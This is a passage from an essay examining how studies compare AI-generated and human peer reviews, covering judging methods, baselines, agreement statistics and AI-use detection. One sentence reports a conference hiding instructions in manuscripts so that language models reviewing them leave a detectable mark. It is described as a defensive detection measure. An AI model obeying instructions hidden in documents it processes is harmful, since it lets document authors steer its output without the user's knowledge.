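| 54% | about 1,225 |

Ties don't count towards *n*. If judges call a tie on 30% of papers, it takes about 277 papers to get 194 decided pairs.

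The pairs should also come from different papers. In the invented case, a judge could compare the AI review with each of the three human reviews and prefer it every time because it found the leaked test data. All three wins would then depend on one discovery about one paper. The safest approach is to treat the paper as the unit, for instance by averaging the results within each paper before calculating the win rate.

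### Paid experts against Claude

Every pair of reviews that King and Worthington compared included a human review. King says he set out to prove the value of human reviews, according to Jones (2026), in *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"*. Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews had disagreed, and Dolan (2026) mentions two of them in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. In one, ChatGPT's comments on 119 *BMJ Open* manuscripts were less detailed and less varied than those of the human reviewers. In another, covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

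The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics advice on a draft before they send it to a journal. Specialists in the field choose a reviewer from another institution, who reads the whole anonymised manuscript and writes at least a page and a half. The service pays reviewers well, and those who do a good job may get more work. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. The study included every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews.

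Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had rapidPeer's instructions for reviewers and no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a purpose-built prompt and web search, which it used an average of 12.4 times per review. The prompt instructed Claude to put the two or three most important problems first, avoid padding, and cite only references it had found online. King and Worthington wrote the prompt before judging began and did not adjust it to the judge's scores.

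The judge was GPT-5.5, from a different company. It first used the manuscript to identify which of seven areas applied: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It then ranked the two reviews overall and within each applicable area, and rated each from 0 to 10. It compared every pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the same review won both times.

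GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 pairs and the human review in none. In the other two, its choice changed with the order of the reviews. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that a figure in the study seems to show 134 wins out of 134, with no explanation. The discrepancy makes little difference, because even if the two pairs are undecided, the AI won 98.5% of all pairs, and GPT-5.5 picked it in 266 of 268 readings. Sampling error is not a serious concern either. With no human wins on 124 papers, the true rate of human wins under this judge is probably below 3/124, or 2.4%.

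Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results by area. The AI won every decided pair on weaknesses, methods and sources, 99% of them on figures and tables, and 92% on each of the other three areas. For each pair, the same judge compared the same two reviews in all seven areas, so the seven results aren't independent confirmations.

In the ratings, the AI reviews averaged 8.7 and the human reviews 6.0. The gap was widest for sources (9.55 against 4.73) and for figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95), and many of the human reviews did not mention the figures at all. Without web search, Claude won only 62% of the time on sources. A good part of its lead therefore came from looking things up and from covering what the expert had skipped. Both are useful to an author, but neither shows better judgment about the same problem.

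King and Worthington then tested several less flattering explanations.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reviews win | Keep only the 44 pairs of similar length | The AI won all 44 |
| The judge likes AI prose | Have Claude rewrite the human reviews in an AI style | No human review won, and their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87 |
| Weak human reviews drag down the rest | Take the top-rated 40% of human reviews, then the 28 pairs closest to the AI | No human review won |
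| Claude knew the published papers from its training | Compare the matched reviews' ratings by year of submission | 8.2 for 2022 and earlier, 8.1 for 2025–2026 |
| The result depends on one reviewer and one judge | Use Claude and GPT in both roles, in 416 comparisons | The AI won more than 90% under either judge |

They also checked whether the reviews were accurate. A model split the human reviews and the matched AI reviews into single claims about the manuscript and compared each with the text, with the claim's source hidden. It marked a claim wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, for example if a reviewer said robustness checks were missing but they were in section 5. It found errors in 152 of 956 checks of human claims (15.9%) and 57 of 1,039 checks of AI claims (5.5%). At least one error appeared in 64.2% of the human reviews and 37.1% of the AI reviews. The audit left out the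 tuned reviews, which used web search and a longer prompt, so it doesn't show whether their error rate was as low. A separate check of 651 references in the tuned reviews found none that Claude had invented.

### Three editors and ten pairs

In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), three former journal editors each judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI. They picked the AI review 26 times out of 30, and one editor picked it every time.

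The editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time and with one another 80% of the time, but this doesn't show that they were closer to the AI judge than to their own colleagues, as Sina concludes. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review practically every time, so its agreement with the editors reflects how often they chose the AI review, which was 26 times out of 30 (87%). A judge that always chose the AI review would have agreed with them just as often.

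Thirty judgments also sounds like more evidence than it is. When *k* judges read each of *m* pairs, and judgments of the same pair correlate at ρ, the judgments are worth about

*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten pairs, three editors and a correlation of 0.5, that is 30 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 15.

If all three editors saw the same ten pairs, as their 80% agreement suggests, the AI won seven pairs unanimously and two by a majority, and lost one. Three editors and ten pairs give 30 comparisons between one editor and another, so 80% agreement means six disagreements. Each split pair produces two disagreements, so the editors split on three pairs. The human reviews got four votes in total, which must have been divided two, one and one among those three pairs.

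Winning nine pairs out of ten is still a strong result for the AI. If the AI and human reviewers were equally good, the AI would win nine or more pairs only about 1% of the time. But the confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 60% to 98%, and three editors are too few to tell us much about editors in general.

### What the judges could not see

GPT-5.5 made the main ranking from the reviews alone, without the manuscript. This is a serious weakness, because a judge without the paper can reward a review for sounding right. In the invented case, such a judge would read that test data leaked into training and that the error bars are missing, and both would look like sharp criticisms. If the first were false and the second true, the judge would still see the same words and presumably make the same choice.

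King and Worthington addressed this fairly well for the AI judge. In a later check described by Dolan, they gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscript. It still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and never preferred the human review in both orders. The audit of individual claims also favors the AI reviews, though a true claim isn't necessarily worth making.

The objection stands for the human judges. Li argues that the editors could not really assess scientific depth without reading the papers as closely as an author or dedicated reviewer does, and EconoTimes confirms that they had not read the manuscripts. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports that other commentators questioned whether the editors were experts on the papers' subjects. So nobody with close knowledge of a paper compared its two reviews. The papers' authors could have done so, but the survey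 asked them only about the human review they had received.

Li also objects that the study uses one AI to judge another, and AIs make similar judgments. Swapping the models and rewriting the human reviews in an AI style partly address this, but they can't rule out that Claude and GPT share a preference for a certain kind of criticism, however it is worded. The editors' votes are the main evidence against such a preference, so it matters that few editors voted and that they had little information.

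With an average lead of 2.7 points, the AI would win 98.5% of pairs if the lead varied from paper to paper with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which would not be strange. Erz finds a win rate near 100% suspicious in itself because social scientists rarely see effects that large, but a win rate isn't an effect size in that sense. Such a high win rate does mean that the judge hardly ever rated the human expert's review above the AI's, and readers who have had a brilliant referee report may reasonably wonder why.

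Erz also objects that a language model generated the areas of comparison and nobody checked them against areas chosen by people. Dolan says instead that the seven areas were rapidPeer's own and that the AI judge only decided which applied to each manuscript. If Dolan is right, the objection is much weaker. Weighting the areas differently wouldn't put the human reviewers ahead, since they lost at least 92% of decided pairs in every area. The list could still lack something experts do better, such as judging whether the question was worth asking.

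Erz cites the finding that almost all the papers were quantitative, while King and Worthington describe a wide range that includes purely qualitative studies. Both descriptions can be true, but a high average over mostly quantitative papers is poor evidence about reviews of ethnography. King and Worthington accept that extending the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences would take more evidence. Despite these complaints, Erz credits them with extensive checks and a candid discussion of the limits, and thinks language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

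The main limit on this result is the kind of review that reviewers were asked to write. rapidPeer asks for constructive advice on the whole paper and tells reviewers not to dwell on whether it suits a particular journal. That favours a reviewer who comments tirelessly on figures, sources and wording. An expert asked by an editor whether a paper should be published may write three paragraphs about a single flaw, and that review would probably do worse on these seven areas. As Turner notes, the study covers the part of reviewing that helps authors improve a paper, but not the part that helps editors decide what to publish.

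## Which human reviews should the AI be measured against?

King and Worthington mostly compared Claude with one paid adviser per paper, while *ScholarPeer* compared its AI reviewer with the best of a conference panel. The same AI reviewer could win the first comparison and lose the second. Researchers can choose from at least five human baselines.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The average reviewer | Is the AI better than one more reviewer of the usual kind? |
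| The weakest reviewer | Is the AI better than the review the editor would miss least? |
| The best single review | Is the AI as good as the most useful review the author received? |
| The best review on each aspect | Is the AI as good as a composite of several people's strengths? |
| All the panel's points together | Could the AI replace the whole panel? |

In the invented case, the first human reviewer made two fair criticisms and the other two made one each. The AI review made two criticisms that were true and worth making (the missing comparison and the leaked test data). If you count only those, the AI beats the weakest reviewer (1) and the average (1.33), ties with the best (2), and loses to all three reviewers combined (4).

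Real panels show a similar spread. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) sorted criticisms of 3,900 conference papers into 23 topics. One human reviewer covered 5.10 topics on average, and a whole panel covered 9.23. On a sample of these papers, GPT-5.2 covered 84% as many topics as the panel, which is many more than a typical reviewer covered.

The weakest reviewer is the least useful baseline for an editor, because the editor can't know in advance who the weakest will be. The combined human reviews are the most relevant baseline for judging added value, though an AI review can add to them without coming close to matching them.

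### The best of three

If four equally good reviewers review a paper, each is equally likely to write the best review, so any one of them beats the best of the other three only one time in four. Against *n* other reviewers, the chance is 1/(*n* + 1). If review quality is normally distributed, the best of two reviews is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three is about 0.85 above (exactly 3/(2√π)), and the best of four is 1.03 above.

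An AI that wins 45% of the time against the best of three is therefore doing much better than an extra human would. To see how much better, suppose its reviews vary in quality as much as human reviews do but average *d* standard deviations higher. Its chance of beating all three humans is

∫ Φ(*x*)³ φ(*x* − *d*) d*x*

where φ(*x* − *d*) describes how often the AI writes a review of quality *x*, and Φ(*x*)³ is the chance that all three humans fall below it. Setting this to 45% gives a *d* of about 0.68.

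| Opponent | One more human wins | This AI wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest of three | 75% | 89% |
| One of the three at random | 50% | 68% |
| Best of three | 25% | 45% |

Any figure in the last column could truthfully appear in a headline. The 25% also depends on how much the newcomer's work varies. An AI that always wrote an average review would beat the best of three humans only when all three fell below average, which happens 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time.

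Ties complicate the comparison with an extra human reviewer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, which had about three human reviews per paper, GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated reviewer 48.6% of the time. That is nearly twice the 25% expected of another human, but the 25% assumes no ties. If judges sort reviews into three equally common levels and count two on the same level as a match, another human would match or exceed the best of three with a probability of (1³ + 2³ + 3³) / (3 × 3³), or 44%. With ten levels, the probability would be 30%. GPT-5.2 may therefore be far better than a typical extra reviewer or only a little better, depending on how finely the experts distinguished between reviews.

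GPT-5.2 also matched or exceeded the lowest-rated human on 73.4% of papers, which is no better than the 75% expected of another human, even before allowing for ties. On the other 26.6%, its review was rated below every human review. It seems to have ranked first more often than another human would, and last about as often.

### Scoring a held-out human

Rather than calculate how another human would do, researchers can measure it with the control that *ScholarPeer* lacked, a human review held out from its panel. This takes four steps:

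1. Choose papers with at least three human reviews and set one review aside.
2. Disguise it, then have the same judge score it against the remaining reviews on the same rubric.
3. Score the AI review against those same remaining reviews, not the full panel.
4. Repeat with each human review in turn, average within each paper, and report the difference between the AI's score and the human's.

The third step matters because a bigger panel is harder to beat. Comparing the held-out human with two colleagues but the AI with all three reviewers would favor the human.

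Under this control, a typical human should score below 5 on the H-Max scale, because a reviewer held out from a panel of three would beat the best of the other two only one time in three. The single models with web search averaged a little under 5, so they may be better than a typical human reviewer even though they scored below the best one.

Other studies have used versions of this control, most often to measure how closely AI reviews resemble human ones. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) compared one human's score for a paper with the mean of the other humans' scores and found correlations of about 0.5, higher than for the AI reviewer it tested. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Alpha among human reviewers was 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS,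 and alpha between GPT-5 and the human panels was 0.36 and 0.26. By this measure, GPT-5 agrees with human reviewers about as much as they agree with each other, though agreement is low in both cases.

Using overlap between human reviewers as the control for coverage goes back at least to *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023), which found that GPT-4 overlapped with a human reviewer about as much as two humans overlapped with each other. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* applied this control to newer models. GPT-5 raised 52% of the human panel's criticisms at ICLR and 33% at *Nature Communications*, but the figure for a held-out human fell proportionally more, from 27% to 14%. The AI was compared with the full panel and the held-out human only with the remaining reviewers, though this difference matters less when measuring the share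 of criticisms raised than when comparing against the best review.

Deng and colleagues came closest to fully controlling for quality. For each of 1,300 papers, they had GPT-5-Mini score one randomly chosen human review from 1 to 5 against the other human reviews, then scored AI reviews against those same reviews.

| | Held-out human | GPT-5.2 | DeepReviewer-14B | CycleReviewer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
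| Correctness | 3.55 | 3.91 | 3.38 | 3.39 |
| Thoroughness | 2.37 | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.23 |
| Clarity | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.32 | 4.45 |
| Score for the whole paper | 3.61 | 4.51 | 3.97 | 3.07 |

Without the human column, GPT-5.2's 3.01 for thoroughness would look mediocre and CycleReviewer's 4.45 for clarity would look excellent. DeepReviewer-14B beat the held-out human here on the score for the whole paper, but averaged only 3.89 on H-Max. The two results aren't directly comparable because the papers, judges and rubrics differed, but they are consistent with a typical human scoring well below 5 on H-Max.

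This control is limited because "correctness" here means agreement with the remaining human reviews, which is partly another measure of resemblance. The judge also skipped any topic that the human references didn't cover. This protects an AI review from unfair penalties but gives it no credit for raising something new.

### A fair match

Even the right human review is a poor baseline if the reviewer and the AI read different material. The version of the manuscript matters most. If the hospital paper adds the missing comparison, clarifies the method and tones down its conclusion after review, an AI that reads the published version can no longer find Q, R or S. Its coverage may fall from one in four to zero because the revision fixed the problems the reviewers raised.

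Conference websites often keep only the revised paper, so *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* collected ICLR submissions before the revised versions appeared. For *Nature Communications*, it used manuscripts that authors had posted on the preprint site Research Square at the time of submission. Deng and colleagues checked that each PDF was older than its reviews. If it wasn't, they looked for a version posted on a preprint server in the nine months before the reviews came out.

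The human and AI reviewers also need the same files. In the study of *Nature*-family papers by Kim and colleagues, 83% of submissions came with supplementary material and 74% with source code, and the AI reviewers could open all of it. One expert was impressed that an AI had checked the code, and admitted to rarely checking code because it takes too long. Crediting the AI for this is fair if the human reviewers had the code too. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* gave its models at most five figures per paper and removed the reference lists from the *Nature Communications* manuscripts, so the models could hardly judge whether those manuscripts cited the right work.

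The AI and human reviewers should also get the same instructions, as they did in King and Worthington's matched condition. Their time and pay can't be equal, because a ScholarPeer review takes about ten minutes and costs about $1.20. But a study should say whether its human reviewers were unpaid volunteers with many papers to review or, like rapidPeer's reviewers, well paid for one careful report. It should also report how well they knew the subject. ICLR asks reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, so researchers could compare the AI separately with reviewers who rate their confidence highly.

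Length alone can decide the result. GPT-5's ICLR reviews in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* averaged 3,447 words against 454 for humans, with a median of 36 criticisms against 11. To correct for this, the researchers set *K* to the average number of criticisms per human reviewer on each paper, then averaged the AI's coverage over every possible set of *K* of its criticisms. This removed most of GPT-5's lead. The correction may slightly understate the AI's performance, since a random set is as likely to include its least important criticism as its most important. A better test would have the AI rank its criticisms by importance and count only the first *K*.

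Any limit on the number of criticisms should apply to both AI and human reviewers. Kim and colleagues allowed each AI reviewer at most five criticisms per paper but used human reviews of any length, which averaged 8.8 criticisms. They call this a stricter bar for the AI, which is true for coverage. But the limit could raise the AI's percentage of good criticisms, because a reviewer allowed only five can leave out the doubtful ones. In a later test with an AI judge, however, the limit mainly excluded useful points, at least for GPT-5.4. When its limit rose from five to fifteen, the share of its criticisms that the judge rated correct, significant and well supported went from 93.8% to 95.5%, and its coverage of good human criticisms rose from 26.6% to 42.3%.

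### Human reviews that AI helped write

All these comparisons assume that people wrote the human reviews, which is no longer a safe assumption. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on genuine reviews from 2021 and AI-written imitations, then ran it on reviews from later years.

| Year | ICLR reviews classified as AI-generated | *Nature Communications* |
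|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2023 | 0% | 0.35% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 12.3% |

Only one model wrote the imitations, so the detector may miss reviews written by other models. Baumann and colleagues report a similar figure for ICLR 2026, where Pangram, a commercial detector, labeled 15,899 of 75,800 reviews (21%) as AI-generated.

Partial AI use is more common. The management journal *Organization Science* used Pangram to study its own submissions and reviews, and its editors published the analysis in *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). The sample included 10,389 reviews over five years, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026). *More Versus Better, Part III*, one of the journal's essays on the results, reports some AI involvement in over 30% of reviews. An earlier instalment, quoted by Scalene (2026),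 reports nearly 40%.

Detectors can mistake AI-polished human reviews for AI-written ones. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, using reviews from 2017 or earlier, which are certain to be human. Pangram caught 98.3% of fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones, but it labelled 3.1% of the polished ones as AI. They warn that the 21% estimate for ICLR probably includes reviews that AI only partly wrote.

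Polishing can't explain much of the 21%, though. If all the other ICLR reviews had been polished and the same error rates applied, the true share *x* would satisfy 0.983*x* + 0.031(1 − *x*) = 0.21, which gives 19%. Reviews that AI expanded from a person's notes could account for more, but those would also contaminate a human baseline.

If 21% of reviews are AI-generated and spread at random, only 39% (0.79⁴) of four-person panels contain none. An AI review will resemble the other 61% of panels more closely and appear to add less to them, because another AI may already have made its points. Differences in quality between AI reviews and those panels' reviews will also shrink. Baumann and colleagues say that, for this reason, they may have underestimated the difference in similarity between AI-generated and other ICLR reviews.

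Banning reviewers from using AI helps but isn't a complete solution. The machine-learning conference ICML hid instructions in its 2026 manuscripts that made language models leave a detectable mark in any review they wrote. It found that about 1% of reviews were written with AI by people who had agreed not to use it. Researchers could instead use only reviews from before ChatGPT, but those papers and their reviews may be in a model's training data. Comparing ScholarPeer's results by year, as King and Worthington did with Claude's, would be a useful check.

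### Papers and reviewers chosen by their results

Rejected papers make up just 5% of the NeurIPS data that Żurawicki and colleagues could obtain, so they corrected for this by sampling equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Studies of *Nature*-family journals can't do the same, because *Nature Communications*, for example, publishes reviews only of papers it accepts.

Using only accepted papers leaves out weak papers and also overstates how often human panels miss fatal flaws. If a human reviewer had noticed the leaked test data in the invented case, the editor might have rejected the paper, and neither the paper nor its reviews would have entered the dataset. Because nobody noticed, the paper is included and the AI gets credit for catching a flaw that every human missed. The exception is when the authors could repair the flaw and the journal published the original reviews.

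Using the same ratings to pick the "best" human reviewer and to measure the AI's lead can also distort the comparison. Suppose reviewers' true quality and the judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-rated of three reviewers will have a rating about 0.85 × √2 = 1.20 above the mean, but half of that comes from the judge's errors, so this reviewer's true quality is only 0.60 above the mean. An AI whose true quality is 0.90 above the mean would appear to lose to this reviewer despite being better. The bias reverses for the lowest-rated reviewer, whose rating tends to be too low, which makes the AI look better by comparison.

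In the study by Kim and colleagues, the experts who rated the criticisms also picked each paper's top-rated and lowest-rated human reviewers. The study therefore probably underestimates GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated reviewer and overestimates its lead over the lowest-rated one. Having one expert pick the reviewer and another rate the criticisms would remove this bias, and 27 of the 82 papers already have ratings from a second expert.

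## How can each criticism be judged and the AI's additions counted?

Scoring each criticism separately means the judge doesn't have to weigh the leaked test data (T) against the supposedly missing error bars (U). Researchers can then also check whether a human reviewer had already made each criticism.

Kim and colleagues judged each criticism and counted the AI's additions for the 82 papers in their study, 73 of them from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and other sister journals. The papers covered the physical sciences (38 papers), biology (30) and health (14). Forty-five scientists, about half of them faculty members, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields. The human criticisms came from the journals' first-round reviews, and the AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each AI reviewer could run code and search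 the web, but the researchers blocked the publisher's sites so that the AI couldn't find the published paper or its reviews.

### Three questions about each criticism

The researchers split the human reviews by hand, at bullet points and at words such as "first" and "second". The AI reviews were already lists. An expert then answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is it correct? The main point has to be true of the paper and clearly stated, and the instructions were to answer no in case of any slight doubt.
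2. If it is correct, is it significant? It can be significant (it would help improve the paper), marginally significant (worth keeping in the review, like a typing error) or not significant (better left out).
3. If it is at least marginally significant, do evidence or concrete reasoning support it well?

A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, has the highest level of significance and is well supported. In the invented case, U, the claim that error bars are absent, is incorrect, so nobody rates its significance. V, the typing error, can be correct and well supported but is only marginally significant. Q (the missing comparison) and T can be fully positive.

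"Incorrect" here covers criticisms that are unclear or only partly right, as well as false ones. This may count against the AI reviewers, which often packed several assertions into one main point in the examples that Kim and colleagues reproduce. If a point contains five independent assertions and each has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 86% (0.97⁵).

### A shortlist against a full list

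After rating the criticisms, the experts named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. These are the averages across papers:

| | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Well supported | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
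| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong or unclear more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more significant. In a paper-by-paper comparison, GPT-5.2 led the top-rated human by 11.6 points on fully positive criticisms (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 20.3). Claude and Gemini had smaller leads that could easily be due to chance.

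The counts behind these averages show where GPT-5.2's lead came from. The fully positive share is the share of criticisms that are correct, times the share of those that are significant, times the share of those that are well supported:

- Top-rated human: 0.936 × 0.535 × 0.954 = 0.478
- GPT-5.2: 0.869 × 0.677 × 0.996 = 0.586

The results differ slightly from the table because papers with more criticisms count for more here. GPT-5.2's lead depends on its correct criticisms being significant more often than the human's. If they had been significant only as often, its share would have been 0.869 × 0.535 × 0.996 = 0.463, a little below the human's.

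The reviewers' instructions partly explain that difference. The prompt limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms and instructed them to raise only significant issues, put the most important first, and write nothing if they found none. The human reviewers had no limit and also made many small corrections of the kind authors often welcome. The experts rated 31% of the top-rated humans' correct criticisms marginally significant and 16% not significant.

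For each expert rating of a paper, the top-rated human had made about 5.0 fully positive criticisms on average, and GPT-5.2 about 2.4. GPT-5.2's percentage was higher, at 60.0% against 48.2%, but it was based on a shortlist, while the human percentage was based on a full list. If the human reviewers had also picked out their five best points, their percentage would surely have been much higher. The percentages are relevant to an author who wants to know whether the next point is worth reading, but much less so to one who wants to know which review contains more help.

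The experts' verdicts on whole reviews fit this reading. GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers. Claude did so on only 32.1% and Gemini on 30.3%, although both had a slightly higher percentage of fully positive criticisms than the top-rated human. Claude's and Gemini's rates of matching or exceeding that human are within the 25% to 44% expected of one more human reviewer.

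### Why 85.8% agreement can give a kappa of 0.28

Two experts independently rated the criticisms of 27 papers, 908 in all. On whether a criticism was correct, they agreed 85.8% of the time:

| | Criticisms |
|---|---|
| Both experts said correct | 743 |
| Both said incorrect | 36 |
| They disagreed | 129 |

Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

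On average, an expert called 88.9% of these criticisms correct. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 0.889² + 0.111² = 80.3% of the time. The experts actually agreed 85.8% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803), or 0.28, usually labeled "fair". If the experts had called half the criticisms incorrect, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85.8% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. Kappa is low here largely because the experts called most of the criticisms correct, which makes chance agreement high.

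Kim and colleagues therefore prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement for two categories as 2 × 0.889 × 0.111 = 19.7%. For the same 908 criticisms, AC1 is (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) = 0.82, or "almost perfect".

When one expert called a criticism correct, the other agreed 92% of the time, but when one called it incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time (72 of 201). For 55 of the 82 papers, only one expert decided whether the criticisms were correct. Both facts matter for the comparison of 86.2% with 92.3%, because the difference depends on a fairly small number of criticisms that an expert called incorrect.

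On significance, the experts chose the same one of three levels only 59.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. Skewed ratings explain less of the low kappa here. The experts had to judge how much a change would improve a paper, and specialists differ about that. They also had no training session to agree on the boundary between "significant" and "marginally significant".

GPT-5.2's lead depends on significance, so this is the weakest part of the result. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between reviewers rather than create one. A preference shared by the experts is a more serious possibility. The AI criticisms had a heading, a main point and quotations with comments, while each human criticism was a plain paragraph, so the experts could probably tell them apart. The layout must also have helped the AI reviewers on the third question, because their prompt required them to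 quote evidence and nobody had asked the human reviewers to.

### When two criticisms are the same

To count additions, Kim and colleagues divided each criticism into its target (the part of the paper it concerns), the criticism proper (what is wrong there) and the evidence. Two criticisms match if they concern the same target and the same fault, even if their evidence differs. If one reviewer says a figure lacks error bars and another says its colours are hard to read, the two criticisms share a target but don't match.

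The strictness of the matching rule affects how much an AI review seems to add. Suppose a human reviewer in the invented case had written that the model's accuracy looked too good to be true. That comment and T concern the same result, but only T identifies the leaked test data. Under the rule they don't match, so T still counts as an addition, even though the human comment might have led the authors to the leak. Under a looser rule that compared only targets, T would count as a repeat.

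There were 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, so the researchers used GPT-5.4 to match them. They tested it on 164 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It recognised 61 of 70 true matches, a sensitivity of 87.1%, and correctly rejected 91 of 94 other pairs, a specificity of 96.8%. That is accurate, but true matches are so rare that even a few false ones distort the count. The researchers corrected for this with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

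true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the matcher labels 5% of pairs as matches. The corrected share is (0.05 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.018 / 0.839, or about 2%. You can check this with 1,000 pairs, of which 21 truly match. The matcher finds about 18 or 19 of the 21 and wrongly adds 3.2% of the other 979, which is about 31, so most of the roughly 50 pairs it labels as matches are false.

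The correction changes the real results in the same way:

| Both criticisms come from | Observed matches | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0 to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3 to 9.0% |
| Two AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2 to 25.4% |

The first two rows depend heavily on the three false matches in the test. With six false matches, specificity would have been 93.6%, and the corrected overlap between human reviewers would have been zero. The test also contained no pairs of human criticisms, so the researchers had to assume that the matcher makes the same errors on such pairs.

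AI reviewers clearly overlapped with one another more than humans did, but probably not six times more, as the percentages of matching pairs suggest. Those percentages depend on how many criticisms each review contains. Two AI reviews with the average 4.2 criticisms each form about 18 pairs, and 20.9% of those is 3.7 matches. Two human reviews with the average 8.8 criticisms each form about 77 pairs, and 3.4% of those is 2.6 matches. The AI reviewers therefore had roughly 0.9 matches per criticism and the humans 0.3, a threefold difference. Some overlap was also to be expected because all three models received the same prompt and were asked for a paper's most important problems. Still, the experts noticed the repetition too, and a second AI review of this kind will usually add much less than the first.

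### Half a new point per review

The experts' ratings show that most of the 26% of AI criticisms with no human match were sound:

| | AI criticisms with a human match | AI criticisms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.4% | 81.8% |
| Significant, if correct | 63.5% | 57.6% |
| Well supported, if at least marginally significant | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Fully positive | 54.8% | 48.1% |

The unmatched criticisms were somewhat less important, which makes sense if a panel of specialists tends to notice the biggest problems. But the differences are small, and nothing here suggests that the AI reviewers' criticisms went unmatched mainly because they were wrong.

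These figures give a rough estimate of added value. An average AI review had 4.2 criticisms, of which 26% were new, and 48.1% of the new ones were fully positive. That comes to 4.2 × 0.26 × 0.481 = 0.5, or one good new criticism for every two AI reviews. On 53 of the papers, Kim and colleagues found that panels of three human reviewers made an average of 3.9 fully positive criticisms that only one reviewer raised, or 1.3 per reviewer. The real gap is smaller, because each human was compared with only two other reviewers, while the AI was usually compared with three. Still, another human review would probably have added more than an AI review did, mainly because human reviews contain more criticisms. About 15% of the humans' criticisms were both good and new, compared with 12.5% of the AI's.

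The 26% is uncertain because each AI criticism went through about 23 comparisons with human ones. If the matcher's errors were independent, a new criticism would have only a 0.968²³ = 47% chance of getting through all 23 without a false match, so an uncorrected count would treat about half of the real additions as repeats. Kim and colleagues report the 26% as a corrected figure, with an interval from 16% to 35%, but their formula applies to pairs, and they don't explain how they adapted it to this share.

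That interval is also hard to reconcile with the one for pairs. If only 0.3% of human–AI pairs (the bottom of the range in the earlier table) truly matched, then at most 7% of AI criticisms (0.3% × 23) could have had a human match, and at least 93% would have been new. The AI reviewers may have added much more than the study suggests. Experts could check this with little work by reviewing a random sample of the supposed matches.

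In their written comments, experts most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the submitted code (28), which in several cases exposed bugs or leaked data. T is one such discovery. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found a similar split when it grouped human and AI comments by topic. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty or the paper as a whole, while AI systems wrote most of the comments on individual claims, experiments and formal mathematics.

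### What the AI reviews missed

Coverage is the share of a human reviewer's criticisms that another reviewer also makes. One AI reviewer covered 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and another human covered 26%. Three AI reviewers together covered 46%, although they commented on 83% of the same targets. The AI reviewers mostly looked at the same parts of the paper as the humans but often objected to something else.

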